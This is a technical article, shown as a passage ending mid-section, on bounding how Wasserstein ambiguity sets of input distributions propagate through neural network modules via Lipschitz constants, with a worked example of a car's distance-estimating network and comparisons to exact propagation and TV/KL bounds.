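# Propagating Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets Through Neural Network Modules with Lipschitz Bounds

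## Wasserstein balls, pushforwards and Lipschitz constants

A Wasserstein ambiguity set contains every probability distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of a reference distribution. Engineers use such sets when they know only roughly how their data will behave and want a guarantee that holds for every distribution in the set. The approach comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research that seeks the decision with the best result under the worst distribution in a set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it back to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Control engineers and machine-learning researchers now use it too, often for uncertain quantities such as camera images, which go through a neural network before anything acts on them. They need to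 know which distributions can come out of the network when any distribution in the set goes in.

The concern is distribution shift, a systematic change between the distribution a system met in training or testing and the one it meets in use. For example, it might rain on one drive in ten in training and one in three after launch. Many methods allow only a restricted kind of change. Under covariate shift, for instance, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input keeps the same distribution. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the joint distribution of inputs and answers change. That is the more cautious choice for a car, because rain changes both the images and the gaps that drivers leave.

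### Why the next module needs a set

A driverless car runs a chain of modules, such as a camera, a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead, and a planner that decides when to brake. Engineers often verify such chains by assume-guarantee reasoning. They state an assumption about each module's input and a guarantee about its output, then check that each module's guarantee implies the next module's assumption. For example, a planner might come with a proof that the car stops in time if the distance estimate is rarely several metres too long. That proof is useful only once someone shows that the network's estimates meet this condition.

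A learned module usually has no such guarantee. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), these missing specifications make the safety of such systems hard to analyse. One answer is a perception contract, an over-approximation of the network's behaviour that is still tight enough to complete the proof about the whole system. Researchers have built such contracts for lane keeping and automated landing. But they check the network against its contract on recorded data, because the network and its surroundings are too complicated for a proof, so the check covers only the recorded conditions.

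Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that nobody had studied these contracts under a visual distribution other than the one used to build the model. They put confidence intervals around the probabilities of the vision module's estimates and compute the highest probability of failure over every distribution within those intervals. They then use data from a new environment to calculate the probability that it falls within the intervals too. This last step requires runs in the new environment. A designer without them can instead start with a set of distributions at the network's input, compute a set that contains every output distribution the network can produce from them, and give the planner that second set as its assumption.

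### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

The designer needs a distance between distributions to say that one is near another. Suppose the car ahead is 20 m away half the time and 30 m away the other half in the training data. Call this distribution P. In use, it is 21 m away half the time and 33 m away the other half. Call this distribution Q.

Optimal transport measures the gap between P and Q by the work needed to turn P into Q. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand and a transport plan as an instruction for reshaping one into the other. Formally, a plan is a coupling, a joint distribution whose marginals are P and Q. Santambrogio (2010), in *Introduction to Optimal Transport Theory*, describes it as a list of how many particles go from x to y for each pair of points (x, y). Gaspard Monge's 1781 problem required all the mass at one point to go to one destination.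 Leonid Kantorovich's version of the 1940s lets the mass split, so a coupling always exists, even when P sits on one point and Q on two.

There are many couplings of the P and Q above. One sends 20 to 21 and 30 to 33, with an average move of 2 m. The crossed plan, 20 to 33 and 30 to 21, has an average of 11 m. If each half of P splits evenly between the two destinations, the average is 6.5 m. The Wasserstein distance of order p takes the best plan available:

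W_p(P, Q) = the smallest value, over all couplings, of (average of dᵖ)^(1/p),

where d is the length of a move and p is at least 1. The first plan is the best one here for every p. It gives W_1 = 2 m and W_2 = √((1² + 3²)/2) ≈ 2.24 m.

For distributions on a line, W_1 equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, which *Dynamics of Data-driven Ambiguity Sets for Hyperbolic Conservation Laws with Uncertain Inputs* (2020) includes among its preliminaries. This gives a quick check on W_1. Here the two curves differ by one half from 20 to 21 metres and from 30 to 33 metres, so the area is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

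A larger p gives more weight to long moves, and in the limit only the longest move matters. W_∞ is the smallest value the longest move can take over all couplings, which is 3 m in the example. Equivalently, P and Q are within W_∞ distance ε if some coupling keeps every pair of matched points within ε of each other (*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, 2022).

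### The ball, and how far a little mass can go

The ambiguity set, or Wasserstein ball, of radius ε centred at P contains every distribution Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε. A W_1 ball of radius 2 m around the training distribution above just contains the distribution in use, but a W_2 or W_∞ ball of the same radius does not. At radius zero, the ball contains only P, so the guarantee covers only that distribution. On a bounded space, a ball whose radius is the greatest distance between two points contains every distribution, so the guarantee becomes a worst case over all inputs.

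(Conventions differ on one point. Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport*, put the limit on the average cost and take no root, so for a squared cost their radius is the square of the one used here.)

The same authors give a small example that matters a great deal for safety. Put all of the centre's mass at 0, and let Q leave most of it there but move a fraction 1/t to the point tε. The average move is (1/t) × tε = ε, whatever t is. So every such Q lies in the W_1 ball of radius ε, including those in which a tiny fraction has gone an enormous distance. With ε = 0.1 m:

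| Share of the mass that moves | How far it moves | W_1 | W_2 | W_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all of it | 0.1 m | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 m | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 m | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 m | 0.1 | 3.16 | 100 |

All four rows are in the W_1 ball of radius 0.1. Only the first is also in the W_∞ ball of that radius, where each unit of mass can move at most 0.1 m.

Moving a fraction m of the mass a distance r adds m·rᵖ to the average p-th power of the distance moved, which a W_p ball of radius ε limits to εᵖ. So m can be at most (ε/r)ᵖ. With a radius of 0.1 metres, at most one thousandth of the mass can move 100 metres under W_1, one millionth under W_2, and none under W_∞.

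Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues consider it a strength that the W_1 ball includes distributions with "black swans", rare and extreme events that nobody can predict, while still limiting how probable they are. Whether a designer wants this depends on the threat. The W_∞ ball suits an attacker who alters every image slightly, and Kuhn and colleagues note its close connection to research on adversarial attacks. The W_1 ball is a much better model of a camera that works nearly all the time but is blinded by the sun once in a thousand frames.

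The table also shows that the balls are nested. For any fixed coupling, the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distance never falls as p rises, by Jensen's inequality. This holds for every coupling, so it also holds after minimizing over couplings, which gives W_1 ≤ W_2 ≤ … ≤ W_∞. At equal radius, the W_∞ ball therefore lies inside the W_2 ball, which lies inside the W_1 ball, and a guarantee for the W_1 ball covers the other two.

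The other direction costs something. If no two points are more than D apart, then dᵖ ≤ Dᵖ⁻¹·d for every move, which gives

W_p ≤ D^(1 − 1/p) · W_1^(1/p).

With D = 100 m and W_1 = 0.1 m, this bound allows W_2 up to √(100 × 0.1) ≈ 3.16 m, and the last row of the table reaches that value exactly. For p = ∞ the bound is D, which gives the designer no new information.

The Wasserstein distance depends on how far mass moves, so it can be combined with a bound on a network's sensitivity. Two other well-known ways to define a ball around a distribution, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and total variation, handle images badly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome, so its ball contains only distributions that put no mass where the centre puts none. If the centre is a finite set of recorded images, no distribution in the ball can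 include a new image. Total variation measures how much mass has to move but not how far, so it can reach its maximum of 1 even if every image changes only slightly.

### Pushforwards and Lipschitz constants

The pushforward of P through a map f, written f#P, is the distribution of f(x) when x follows P. It gives a set of outputs the same probability that P gives to all the inputs f maps into that set. In the example above, P places the car ahead at 20 m or 30 m with equal probability. If a sensor reports any distance beyond 25 m as 25 m, the pushforward has half its mass at 20 m and half at 25 m. If the sensor's limit is 20 m instead, all the mass is at 20 m.

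The centre of the ball is a distribution made of samples, so the designer can compute its pushforward by running each sample through the map. This takes little compute, even for a large network. Finding the pushforward of the whole ball is harder, because the ball contains infinitely many distributions and most of them put mass on images that nobody has recorded.

A Lipschitz constant gives some control over those unseen inputs. The global Lipschitz constant L of f is the smallest number for which

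‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for any two inputs x and x′.

The map 3x has Lipschitz constant L = 3. The capped sensor has L = 1, because its readings for two distances are never further apart than the distances themselves. If a map f has finite L, it sends every distribution in the W_p ball of radius ε around P into the W_p ball of radius Lε around the pushforward f#P.

L depends on how distance is measured at the input and the output. For example, a map that returns the average brightness of an image with a million grey pixels has a constant of 0.001 if input distance is the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and 1 if it is the largest change in any single pixel. A Lipschitz constant or a Wasserstein radius therefore means little unless the norms behind it are stated.

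A continuous function on a compact set (in ordinary space, one that is closed and bounded) need not have a finite L. For example, √x is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but its slope grows without limit near 0. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues are therefore wrong to remark that such functions satisfy the condition trivially. Networks built from matrix multiplications and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers by zero, do have a finite L, because they consist of finitely many linear pieces and the steepest piece determines L. This does not establish how large L is or whether anyone can compute it.

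### The running example

One invented case will carry the numbers from here on. None of its figures describes a real car or a real network.

A network takes a camera image x and returns an estimate f(x) of the distance to the car ahead, always between 0 and 100 m. The error is f(x) − y, where y is the true distance, so a positive error means the car is closer than estimated. An error of 6 m or more is unsafe.

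The centre distribution is over pairs (x, y), because the image alone does not determine the error. Its pushforward through the error map gives an error of 0 m with probability 0.999 and 3 m with probability 0.001, so the average error is 3 mm. The probability of an unsafe error at the centre is zero.

The ambiguity set is a W_1 ball of radius 0.1 around that centre. The cost of moving one pair to another is the L2 pixel distance between the images plus the difference between the true distances in metres:

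d((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖₂ + |y − y′|.

*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) uses a transport cost of the same form for regression problems, but for classification it puts a weight κ on the second term. Here the weight is 1, so a metre of true distance adds as much to the cost as one unit of pixel distance. The designer chooses this weight, and a different choice would give a different ball.

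A ball of radius 0.1 allows small changes to every image or large changes to a few. Suppose each image has a million grey pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the true distances to the car ahead stay fixed. The ball then allows a change of 0.0001 in every pixel of every image, which is too small to see. It also allows a change of 0.1 in every pixel of one image in a thousand, about what a bad exposure setting might cause. Since no two such images are more than 1,000 apart, one image in ten thousand can even change into any other image.

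## How a ball of input distributions maps to a ball of output distributions

A Lipschitz constant limits the distance between two outputs, and a short coupling argument extends this limit to the distance between two output distributions.

### The rule and its proof

Let P and Q be two input distributions, and let f be a map with global Lipschitz constant L. The rule is

W_p(f#P, f#Q) ≤ L · W_p(P, Q).

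The proof has four steps.

1. Take the best coupling of P and Q. It matches each input x from P with an input x′ from Q, and the average of ‖x − x′‖ᵖ over the matched pairs equals W_p(P, Q)ᵖ.
2. Push both members of every pair through f. The outputs f(x) follow f#P and the outputs f(x′) follow f#Q, so the pairs (f(x), f(x′)) form a coupling of the two output distributions.
3. Bound the cost of the new coupling. Each output move is at most L times as long as the input move behind it, so the average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ᵖ is at most Lᵖ · W_p(P, Q)ᵖ.
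4. Compare with the best coupling of the outputs. It costs no more than this one. Taking the p-th root gives the rule.

If Q lies within ε of P, its pushforward f#Q therefore lies within Lε of f#P. The same argument works for W_∞, with the longest move in place of the average. *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018) proves the case p = 1 for any input and output metrics. The paper uses this result to bound a deep classifier's worst-case training loss over a Wasserstein ball, by pushing the ball through the hidden layers and then solving a convex problem for the last layer.

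In the car-following example, the car ahead was at 20 m or 30 m in training and at 21 m or 33 m in use, so the two distributions are a W_1 distance of 2 m apart. A map that triples its input sends these to 60 m or 90 m and to 63 m or 99 m, which are 6 m apart, the most the rule allows for L = 3. The sensor that reports anything beyond 25 m as 25 m has L = 1, so the rule allows up to 2 m between the two distributions of readings. The actual distance is 0.5 m, because the sensor reports both 30 m and 33 m as 25 m.

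No multiplier smaller than L works for every P and Q. If P puts all its mass on one input x and Q puts all its mass on another input x′, only one coupling exists, so the input distance is ‖x − x′‖ and the output distance is ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖. Some choice of x and x′ makes the ratio of output distance to input distance arbitrarily close to L. For a particular centre P, though, a smaller multiplier may be enough.

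### The centre, the power and the norms

Computing the new centre takes one run of the network per sample. By the triangle inequality, an engineer can replace the N output points with fewer, as long as the radius grows by the Wasserstein distance between the old centre and the new one. For a network with L = 10, a replacement that moves the centre by 0.05 adds 0.05 to the output radius if it is made after the network, but 0.5 if it is made before.

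In *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025) start from a ball centred on a mixture of Gaussians. Because f can't be evaluated at infinitely many points, they move every point of the mixture to the nearest of a finite set of locations and evaluate f only there. They add the distance this moves the mass to the input radius, then multiply the sum by the Lipschitz constant.

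A radius for a squared cost, such as Aolaritei and colleagues use, must be multiplied by L², not by L, because step 3 lets the average squared move grow by a factor of L². Their example is the map 2x. A W_2 ball of radius 0.1 has a radius of 0.01 in squared cost. The map takes this to 0.04, whose square root is 0.2, as the rule requires. Multiplying 0.01 by 2 would give 0.02, whose square root is about 0.14, and the resulting ball would leave out distributions that the map produces. In general, a cost equal to the p-th power of a distance needs a factor of Lᵖ.

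Aolaritei, Lanzetti and Dörfler (2023), in *Capture, Propagate, and Control Distributional Uncertainty*, repeat the example with the plain distance as the cost, where the factor is 2. They correctly give the new radius as 2ε, but then mistakenly say that a factor of 2² is needed.

L must be measured in the same input norm as the ball. The map that averages the brightness of a million pixels has a constant of 0.001 in the L2 norm and 1 in the norm that measures the largest change in any pixel. If an engineer describes the shift by a W_∞ ball in which any pixel may change by up to 0.1, and then multiplies by the L2 constant, they get an output radius of 0.0001. The correct radius is 0.1, which an image that is brighter by 0.1 everywhere attains, so the engineer's radius is too small by a factor of 1,000. An engineer who knows only the L2 constant can convert it, but must multiply it by 1,000,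 because a change of size 1 in every pixel has an L2 length of √1,000,000 = 1,000.

The output norm must be the one used to state the next module's assumption. The choice is obvious when the output is a single number such as a distance, but a network that returns a distance in metres and an angle in radians needs an explicit choice of how many radians count as one metre. The Lipschitz constant L depends on that choice.

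### Noise

Suppose a module returns f(x) + w, where w is random noise independent of x. If we know the distribution of w exactly, the noise adds nothing to the radius. We can couple the inputs as before and use the same draw of w for both members of each pair. The noise then cancels in the difference (f(x) + w) − (f(x′) + w), so the distance between the outputs is the same as without noise.

If the engineer knows only that the distribution of w lies within ε_w of some reference distribution, the radii add:

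output radius = Lε + ε_w.

Aolaritei and colleagues prove this by replacing the input distribution while holding the noise distribution fixed, then replacing the noise distribution, and adding the two distances. With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and a noise radius of 0.05 m, the output radius is 0.15 m. The new centre consists of every sum of an output sample and a noise sample, so N outputs and M noise samples give N × M points.

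The resulting ball can contain distributions that the module cannot produce. In an example from the same authors, the signal is always 1 before noise is added, the noise is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, and the signal's distribution may move by up to 0.1 in Wasserstein distance. The output ball is therefore centred on a distribution that gives equal probability to 1.9 and 2.1. A distribution with all its mass at 2 lies within 0.1 of that centre, but no signal can produce it because adding this independent noise always leaves some spread.

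Independence is essential here. Let a module's output and the noise each be +1 or −1 with equal probability. If they are independent, their sum is 0 half the time and ±2 the other half. If the noise always cancels the output, the sum is always 0. The output and the noise have the same distributions in both cases, so both radii are zero, yet the two distributions of the sum are 1 apart in W_1. Fog could cause this kind of dependence on the road, since it changes the image and also makes the sensor noisier. A safer approach is to put one ball around the joint distribution of (x, w).

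Noise can also multiply a signal, as a drifting sensor gain does. Aolaritei and colleagues show that the radius for a product of two independent quantities is ε₁ε₂ + ε₁M₂ + ε₂M₁, where M₁ and M₂ are the average sizes of the two quantities under their centres (for p = 1). If the distances are centred on the 20 m and 30 m of training with a radius of 2 m, and the gain is centred on 1 with a radius of 0.01, the product has a radius of 0.02 + 2 + 0.25 = 2.27 m. The last term grows with the average distance, so a 1% uncertainty in the gain matters more when distances are long.

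### Why a ball on images does not bound the error

The planner in the running example needs a bound on the error f(x) − y, but applying the rule to the images only gives a ball around the distribution of the estimate f(x).

Suppose there are only two images, A with a true distance of 20 m and B with a true distance of 30 m. Each appears half the time, and the network estimates both correctly. Now suppose the true distances are swapped, so that A has 30 m and B has 20 m. Something like this can happen on the road, since a small car nearby can look much like a big car further away. The images, the true distances and the estimates each have the same distribution as before, so all three Wasserstein distances between old and new distributions are zero. But the error, which was always 0, is now −10 m half the time and +10 m the other half, and an error of +10 m is unsafe. So even an image ball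 of radius zero allows a shift that makes half of all estimates unsafe, whatever L is.

A ball of image distributions would be enough if the true distance were a fixed function h of the image with Lipschitz constant L_h, because the error f(x) − h(x) would then depend only on x and have a Lipschitz constant of at most L + L_h. But L_h is unknown for real scenes, and when A and B are exchanged, no single h covers both training and use.

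### The joint ball and the constant max(L, 1)

In the running example, the ball contains distributions over pairs (x, y), and changing a true distance also adds to W_1, so the exchange no longer has zero W_1 distance from the original. The exchange can be made by changing every true distance by 10 m or by turning each image into the other, so its W_1 distance from the original is the smaller of 10 and ‖A − B‖₂. A ball of radius 0.1 rules out the full exchange unless the two images are almost identical, but it still allows the exchange in one frame in a hundred, because 0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

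The error map is e(x, y) = f(x) − y. For two pairs,

|e(x, y) − e(x′, y′)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + |y − y′| ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂ + |y − y′|.

The first term has a factor of L and the second a factor of 1, so the sum is at most max(L, 1) times the transport cost, ‖x − x′‖₂ + |y − y′|. No smaller constant works, because changing only the true distance changes the error by the same amount, and changing only the image can change the error by a factor arbitrarily close to L times the change in the image.

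By this rule, every error distribution the ball can produce lies within max(L, 1) × 0.1 of the centre, whose average error is 0.003 m.

| L of the network (metres per unit of pixel distance) | Constant for the error | W_1 radius of the error ball | Largest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 m | 0.103 m |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 m | 0.103 m |
| 10 | 10 | 1 m | 1.003 m |
| 100 | 100 | 10 m | 10.003 m |
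| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 m | 100 m |

The last column uses the fact that two distributions within W_1 distance r have means within r of each other, since the means cannot differ by more than the average distance that probability mass moves. In the bottom row, the limit comes from the range of the error instead. If true distances also lie between 0 and 100 m, no error can exceed 100 m in size, and the ball contains practically every possible error distribution. The rule is therefore no use to the planner once L reaches about 1,000.

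The network in the top row has L = 0, so it returns the same number for every image. Its error ball still has a radius of 0.1 m, because the true distances can shift while the estimate stays the same. Reducing L below 1 does not shrink this ball.

The 1 in max(L, 1) comes from the weight on true distance. With a cost of ‖x − x′‖₂ + κ|y − y′|, the constant becomes max(L, 1/κ). For a network with L = 10, an engineer could lower κ from 1 to 0.1 and keep the constant at 10. The ball would then allow ten times as much change in the true distances without increasing the error radius of 1 m. An engineer who fixes κ before knowing L will miss this gain in coverage.

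Cranko and colleagues instead keep the output and the true answer as a pair and multiply the weight on the answer by L on the output side. Both terms of the distance then grow by a factor of at most L, so the constant is L rather than max(L, 1). For L below 1, this smaller constant doesn't tighten the bound on the planner's error, which is the difference between the output and the true answer. With L = 0.5, the output radius is 0.05, but a metre of true distance counts for only half a metre in the new metric, so the error can still change by 0.1 m.

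### How loose is the rule?

Aolaritei and colleagues group the Lipschitz rule with the "naive approaches" to propagation. They object that many maps have no Lipschitz constant, that the transport cost may not be a plain distance, and that the bound can be far too large. Using Lᵖ in place of L answers the second objection. The first is a real limit, but mostly for the components around a network. A ReLU network has a finite L, but a rule that brakes whenever the estimate falls below 15 m does not, because its output jumps at 15 m.

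Their first example against simple methods is the constant map that sends every input to 0. Its output distribution is always a point mass at 0, so pushing the centre through the map and keeping the radius unchanged gives a ball that includes distributions that cannot occur. The Lipschitz rule avoids this problem because a constant map has L = 0, so the rule gives the correct radius of 0.

A diagonal matrix gives a better objection to multiplying the radius by the Lipschitz constant. The matrix that multiplies the first coordinate of an n-dimensional input by n and sets the others to 0 has Lipschitz constant n. If the input ball has radius ε and its centre is a point mass at 0, the true output distributions vary only along the first coordinate. The radius nε is right for that coordinate, but the output ball also contains distributions that move mass by nε on average along the other n − 1.

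A network that outputs a single number has only one output direction, so the radius Lε cannot be too large for this reason. If the network is also linear and the pixels can take any value, the rule is exact. Suppose the network returns w·x, so that L = ‖w‖₂. Moving the input by (t − s)w/‖w‖₂² changes the output from s to t, and this move has length |t − s|/‖w‖₂. Every output distribution within Lε of the centre therefore comes from some input distribution within ε. In the running example, any slack arises because the network is steep in some places and flat in others, or because the engineer's figure for L is too high.

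Aolaritei and colleagues also measured how much extra control effort the rule requires in a small control problem. They steered a two-dimensional linear system into a square target in ten steps, using only five recorded noise sequences. The controller had to reach the target with a probability of at least 90% under every distribution in the ball, with as little effort as possible. Compared with a controller designed for the five recordings alone, exact propagation required 8.5% more effort at a radius of 0.1 and 14.9% more at 0.3. Propagation by the Lipschitz constant required 29.3% more. When they moved only the centre and left the radius unchanged, the problem had no solution, probably because the system shrinks the noise to a tenth on entry, so the unscaled radius was much too large. The controller designed for the recordings alone did badly on new noise, so some extra effort was justified.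 But this is one small linear system, chosen from a class for which the exact answer exists, and it gives little idea of how conservative the rule would be for a deep network.

### Exact propagation with a reshaped cost

The proof can overstate the distance between f#P and f#Q in two places. Step 3 replaces the distance between two outputs, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖, with its upper bound, L‖x − x′‖. Step 4 uses the coupling that is optimal for the inputs, though another coupling may give a smaller average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ᵖ. Step 2, which pushes a coupling of the inputs forward to the outputs, adds no error, because every coupling of f#P and f#Q arises this way from some coupling of P and Q, as Aolaritei and colleagues prove. Given a pair of outputs, one can draw the first input from P conditioned on f mapping it to the first output, and the second from Q conditioned on f mapping it to the second. So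 W_p(f#P, f#Q)ᵖ equals the least average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ᵖ over couplings of P and Q.

Their alternative avoids both losses by changing the way of measuring distance at the output. If f has an inverse, the new cost of moving from output y₁ to output y₂ is the old cost of moving between the inputs that produce them:

new cost(y₁, y₂) = c(f⁻¹(y₁), f⁻¹(y₂)).

The centre becomes f#P and the radius stays ε. By Theorem 4 of their paper, the resulting ball is exactly the set of output distributions. For the map f(x) = 2x with cost |x₁ − x₂|, the new cost is |y₁ − y₂|/2, so a radius of ε in the new cost is a radius of 2ε in the ordinary distance.

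The reshaped cost still works for the map x³ on the whole line, where the Lipschitz rule gives no bound because the slope grows without limit and there is no finite L. The reshaped cost between two outputs is the absolute difference between their cube roots, so moving an output from 0 to 1 has a transport cost of 1, as does moving it from 8 to 27. An ordinary ball could not express this, because how far an output can move for a given transport cost depends on where it starts.

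Exactness fails when the output space contains points that f never produces. Suppose f maps a number x to the point (x, 0) in the plane. The left inverse returns the first coordinate and ignores the second, so the new transport cost between (0, 0) and (0, 1) is zero. A ball of any radius around a point mass at (0, 0) therefore contains a point mass at (0, 1), which f cannot produce. Aolaritei and colleagues fix this by mapping every distribution in the ball through the left inverse and then through f, which removes the impossible ones. The same problem would arise in any module whose output has more dimensions than its input, such as a simulator that renders an image from a few numbers.

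Theorem 6 covers linear maps y = Ax, including those with no inverse. It uses the pseudoinverse, a matrix that returns the smallest input that produces a given output. The transport cost must depend only on the difference between the two points, and adding a perpendicular component to a move must not lower the cost. The Euclidean distance meets both conditions. The reshaped ball then contains every possible output distribution. It is exact if A can reach every point of the output space, but it is too large for some matrices that cannot, such as the one that keeps the first of two coordinates and sets the second to zero.

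The diagonal matrix that counted against the Lipschitz rule is another such matrix. Its pseudoinverse ignores every coordinate but the first, so movement along the other n − 1 coordinates adds nothing to the reshaped cost. The reshaped ball therefore contains every distribution along those coordinates, however far away, whereas the Lipschitz ball limits the average move to nε. The plain reshaped ball is much worse than the Lipschitz ball even on the example used against the Lipschitz rule. Projecting it back onto the outputs that the matrix can reach makes it exact again, so an engineer who uses the theorem should not skip the projection.

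The Lipschitz rule is a special case of the reshaped cost. Theorem 4 also covers maps without an inverse. If the transport cost between any two outputs is at most the cost between the inputs that produced them, then the output ball of radius ε contains the pushforward of every distribution in the input ball. The distance ‖y₁ − y₂‖/L satisfies this condition by the definition of L, and a ball of radius ε in that distance is a ball of radius Lε in the ordinary distance. The choice is therefore how closely the output cost should follow the network, and dividing by L is the crudest option.

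### Why exactness is hard to use for deep networks

The distance network maps a million pixels to one distance estimate. Many images give the same estimate, so the network has no inverse and the exact version of Theorem 4 does not apply.

When the centre of the input ball is made of samples, the exact set of outputs still has a simple description. Let rᵢ(t) be the size of the smallest change to sample image xᵢ that makes the network return t. In principle, a distribution of estimates belongs to the exact set if some transport plan carries the samples to it with an average rᵢ(t) of at most ε. But rᵢ(t) is hard to compute, because finding the smallest adversarial perturbation with a given effect means searching a million-dimensional space in which the network's output has no convenient shape. The engineer would have to repeat this search for every sample and every value of t. A gradient-based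 attack finds a change that works but not necessarily the smallest one, so it can overestimate rᵢ(t) and make the output set look smaller than it is.

Replacing rᵢ(t), the smallest change to xᵢ that produces output t, with a lower bound gives a set that still contains every reachable output distribution. The Lipschitz constant L provides such a bound, because moving the output from f(xᵢ) to t requires an input change of at least |t − f(xᵢ)|/L. Using this bound recovers the ball of radius Lε, and any tighter lower bound gives a smaller set.

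Adams and colleagues judge the exact method "effectively limited to linear systems" because of numerical tractability. Their own method encloses the output distributions in an ordinary Wasserstein ball and computes its radius from bounds on how fast f can change around each location. Aolaritei and colleagues acknowledge much of this limitation. Their formulas for linear systems rely on writing the state at any time as one matrix applied to the whole sequence of noise, and a nonlinear system cannot be written this way. They leave noisy nonlinear systems to future work, since their results do not carry over without Lipschitz bounds, and they fall back on the method they call naive.

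If the input ball is convex, the set of its pushforwards through f is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two distributions in it. This holds however irregular f is, because the pushforward of a mixture of P and Q is the same mixture of f#P and f#Q. Adams and colleagues add that the exact output sets are generally not convex and connect this with the nonlinearity of f, but the cause is uncertain noise. For example, suppose a signal and its independent noise are each 0 or 1, with unknown probabilities. The sum could be 0 every time or 2 every time, but it cannot be 0 half the time and 2 the other half, because independent draws would sometimes add up to 1. For a network without uncertain noise, the exact set is convex, and the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find rᵢ(t).

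### Distances that no map can increase

Total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence need no L at all. For any map f, Lipschitz or not,

TV(f#P, f#Q) ≤ TV(P, Q) and KL(f#P ‖ f#Q) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q).

By the data-processing inequality, passing two distributions through the same module cannot increase the total variation distance between them. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Every event at the output ("the estimate exceeds 50 m") corresponds to an event at the input ("the image is one for which the estimate exceeds 50 m"), so the largest difference at the output cannot exceed the largest difference at the input.

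A map cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions, because it can merge outcomes but never split them. Suppose P gives two images probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, Q gives them 0.1 and 0.4, and the distributions agree on everything else. The divergence is 0.3 × ln 4 ≈ 0.42. If the network returns the same estimate for both images, they contribute 0.5 to that estimate's probability under both P and Q, so the divergence between the output distributions is 0.

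So a ball in either measure does not grow as it passes through a network of any depth and then the braking threshold. For rare but severe faults, this gives a better bound than the Lipschitz rule. If glare replaces one image in a thousand, the total variation is at most 0.001, so the probability of an unsafe error rises by at most 0.001 for any network. In W_1, replacing an image completely can move it a distance of up to 1,000, so replacing one in a thousand can shift the distribution by up to 1, ten times the radius in the running example. With L = 10, the error ball would have a radius of 10 m.

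Small changes to every image have the opposite effect. Brightening every pixel by 0.0001 shifts the distribution by only 0.1 in W_1, but unless a brightened image happens to equal a recorded one, the total variation is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. The data-processing inequality still holds, but it gives only the trivial bound of 1 on the total variation at the output.

Adding random noise to every image before it enters the network makes the two distributions overlap. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel, two images at a distance δ have a KL divergence of δ²/(2σ²) and a total variation of at most about 0.4 δ/σ. Averaging over the best coupling, a W_1 shift of 0.1 in the images alone gives a total variation of at most 0.04/σ, and the same bound holds for the network's outputs, with no factor of L. The car would have to run the network on noisy images too. With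 σ = 0.1 the bound is 0.4, which is far too weak for a safety case. Reducing it to 0.04 requires σ = 1, the full range from a black pixel to a white one.

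## Bounding a network's global Lipschitz constant, and how loose the bounds are

The rule needs an upper bound on L, because a number smaller than L can give an output ball that leaves out distributions the network produces. An overestimate still gives a valid ball, but a bigger one. Tighter upper bounds take more computation.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the methods:

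f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 1).

It returns x when x is above 0, zero when x is between −1 and 0, and x + 1 when x is below −1. The slope is 0 or 1 everywhere, so L = 1.

### Multiplying the layer norms

An ordinary feed-forward network alternates linear layers with activation functions such as ReLU. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of maps is at most the product of their constants. In the L2 norm, the constant of a linear layer with weight matrix W is its spectral norm ‖W‖₂, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. A network with K linear layers therefore satisfies

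L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_K‖₂.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit this formula to Szegedy and colleagues and extend it to any function that a deep-learning library can differentiate. The formula is still the bound that takes the least computation, and *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls it "trivial".

The usual way to find ‖W‖₂ is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by W and then by its transpose, rescaling it each time. This also works for convolutions, because automatic differentiation can do the multiplications without writing out the matrix. However, the estimate approaches the norm from below, and slowly if the two largest singular values are close. Stopping early gives a slightly low estimate, and the product of such estimates across layers is not guaranteed to bound the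 network's Lipschitz constant from above.

The bound must also include the Lipschitz constants of the activation functions. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give a constant of about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth activation common in transformers. Omitting this constant over twelve layers can make the bound too small by a factor of 1.13¹² ≈ 4.3. They also correct the sigmoid's constant from 1, which Scaman and Virmaux had used, to ¼. The old value still gives a valid bound, but one that is looser by a factor of 4 for every sigmoid layer.

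A residual block returns x + φ(x), so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus the constant of φ. The product bound for a stack of blocks therefore grows with depth even if every φ has a small constant. For fifty blocks in which φ has a constant of 0.1, the bound is 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117.

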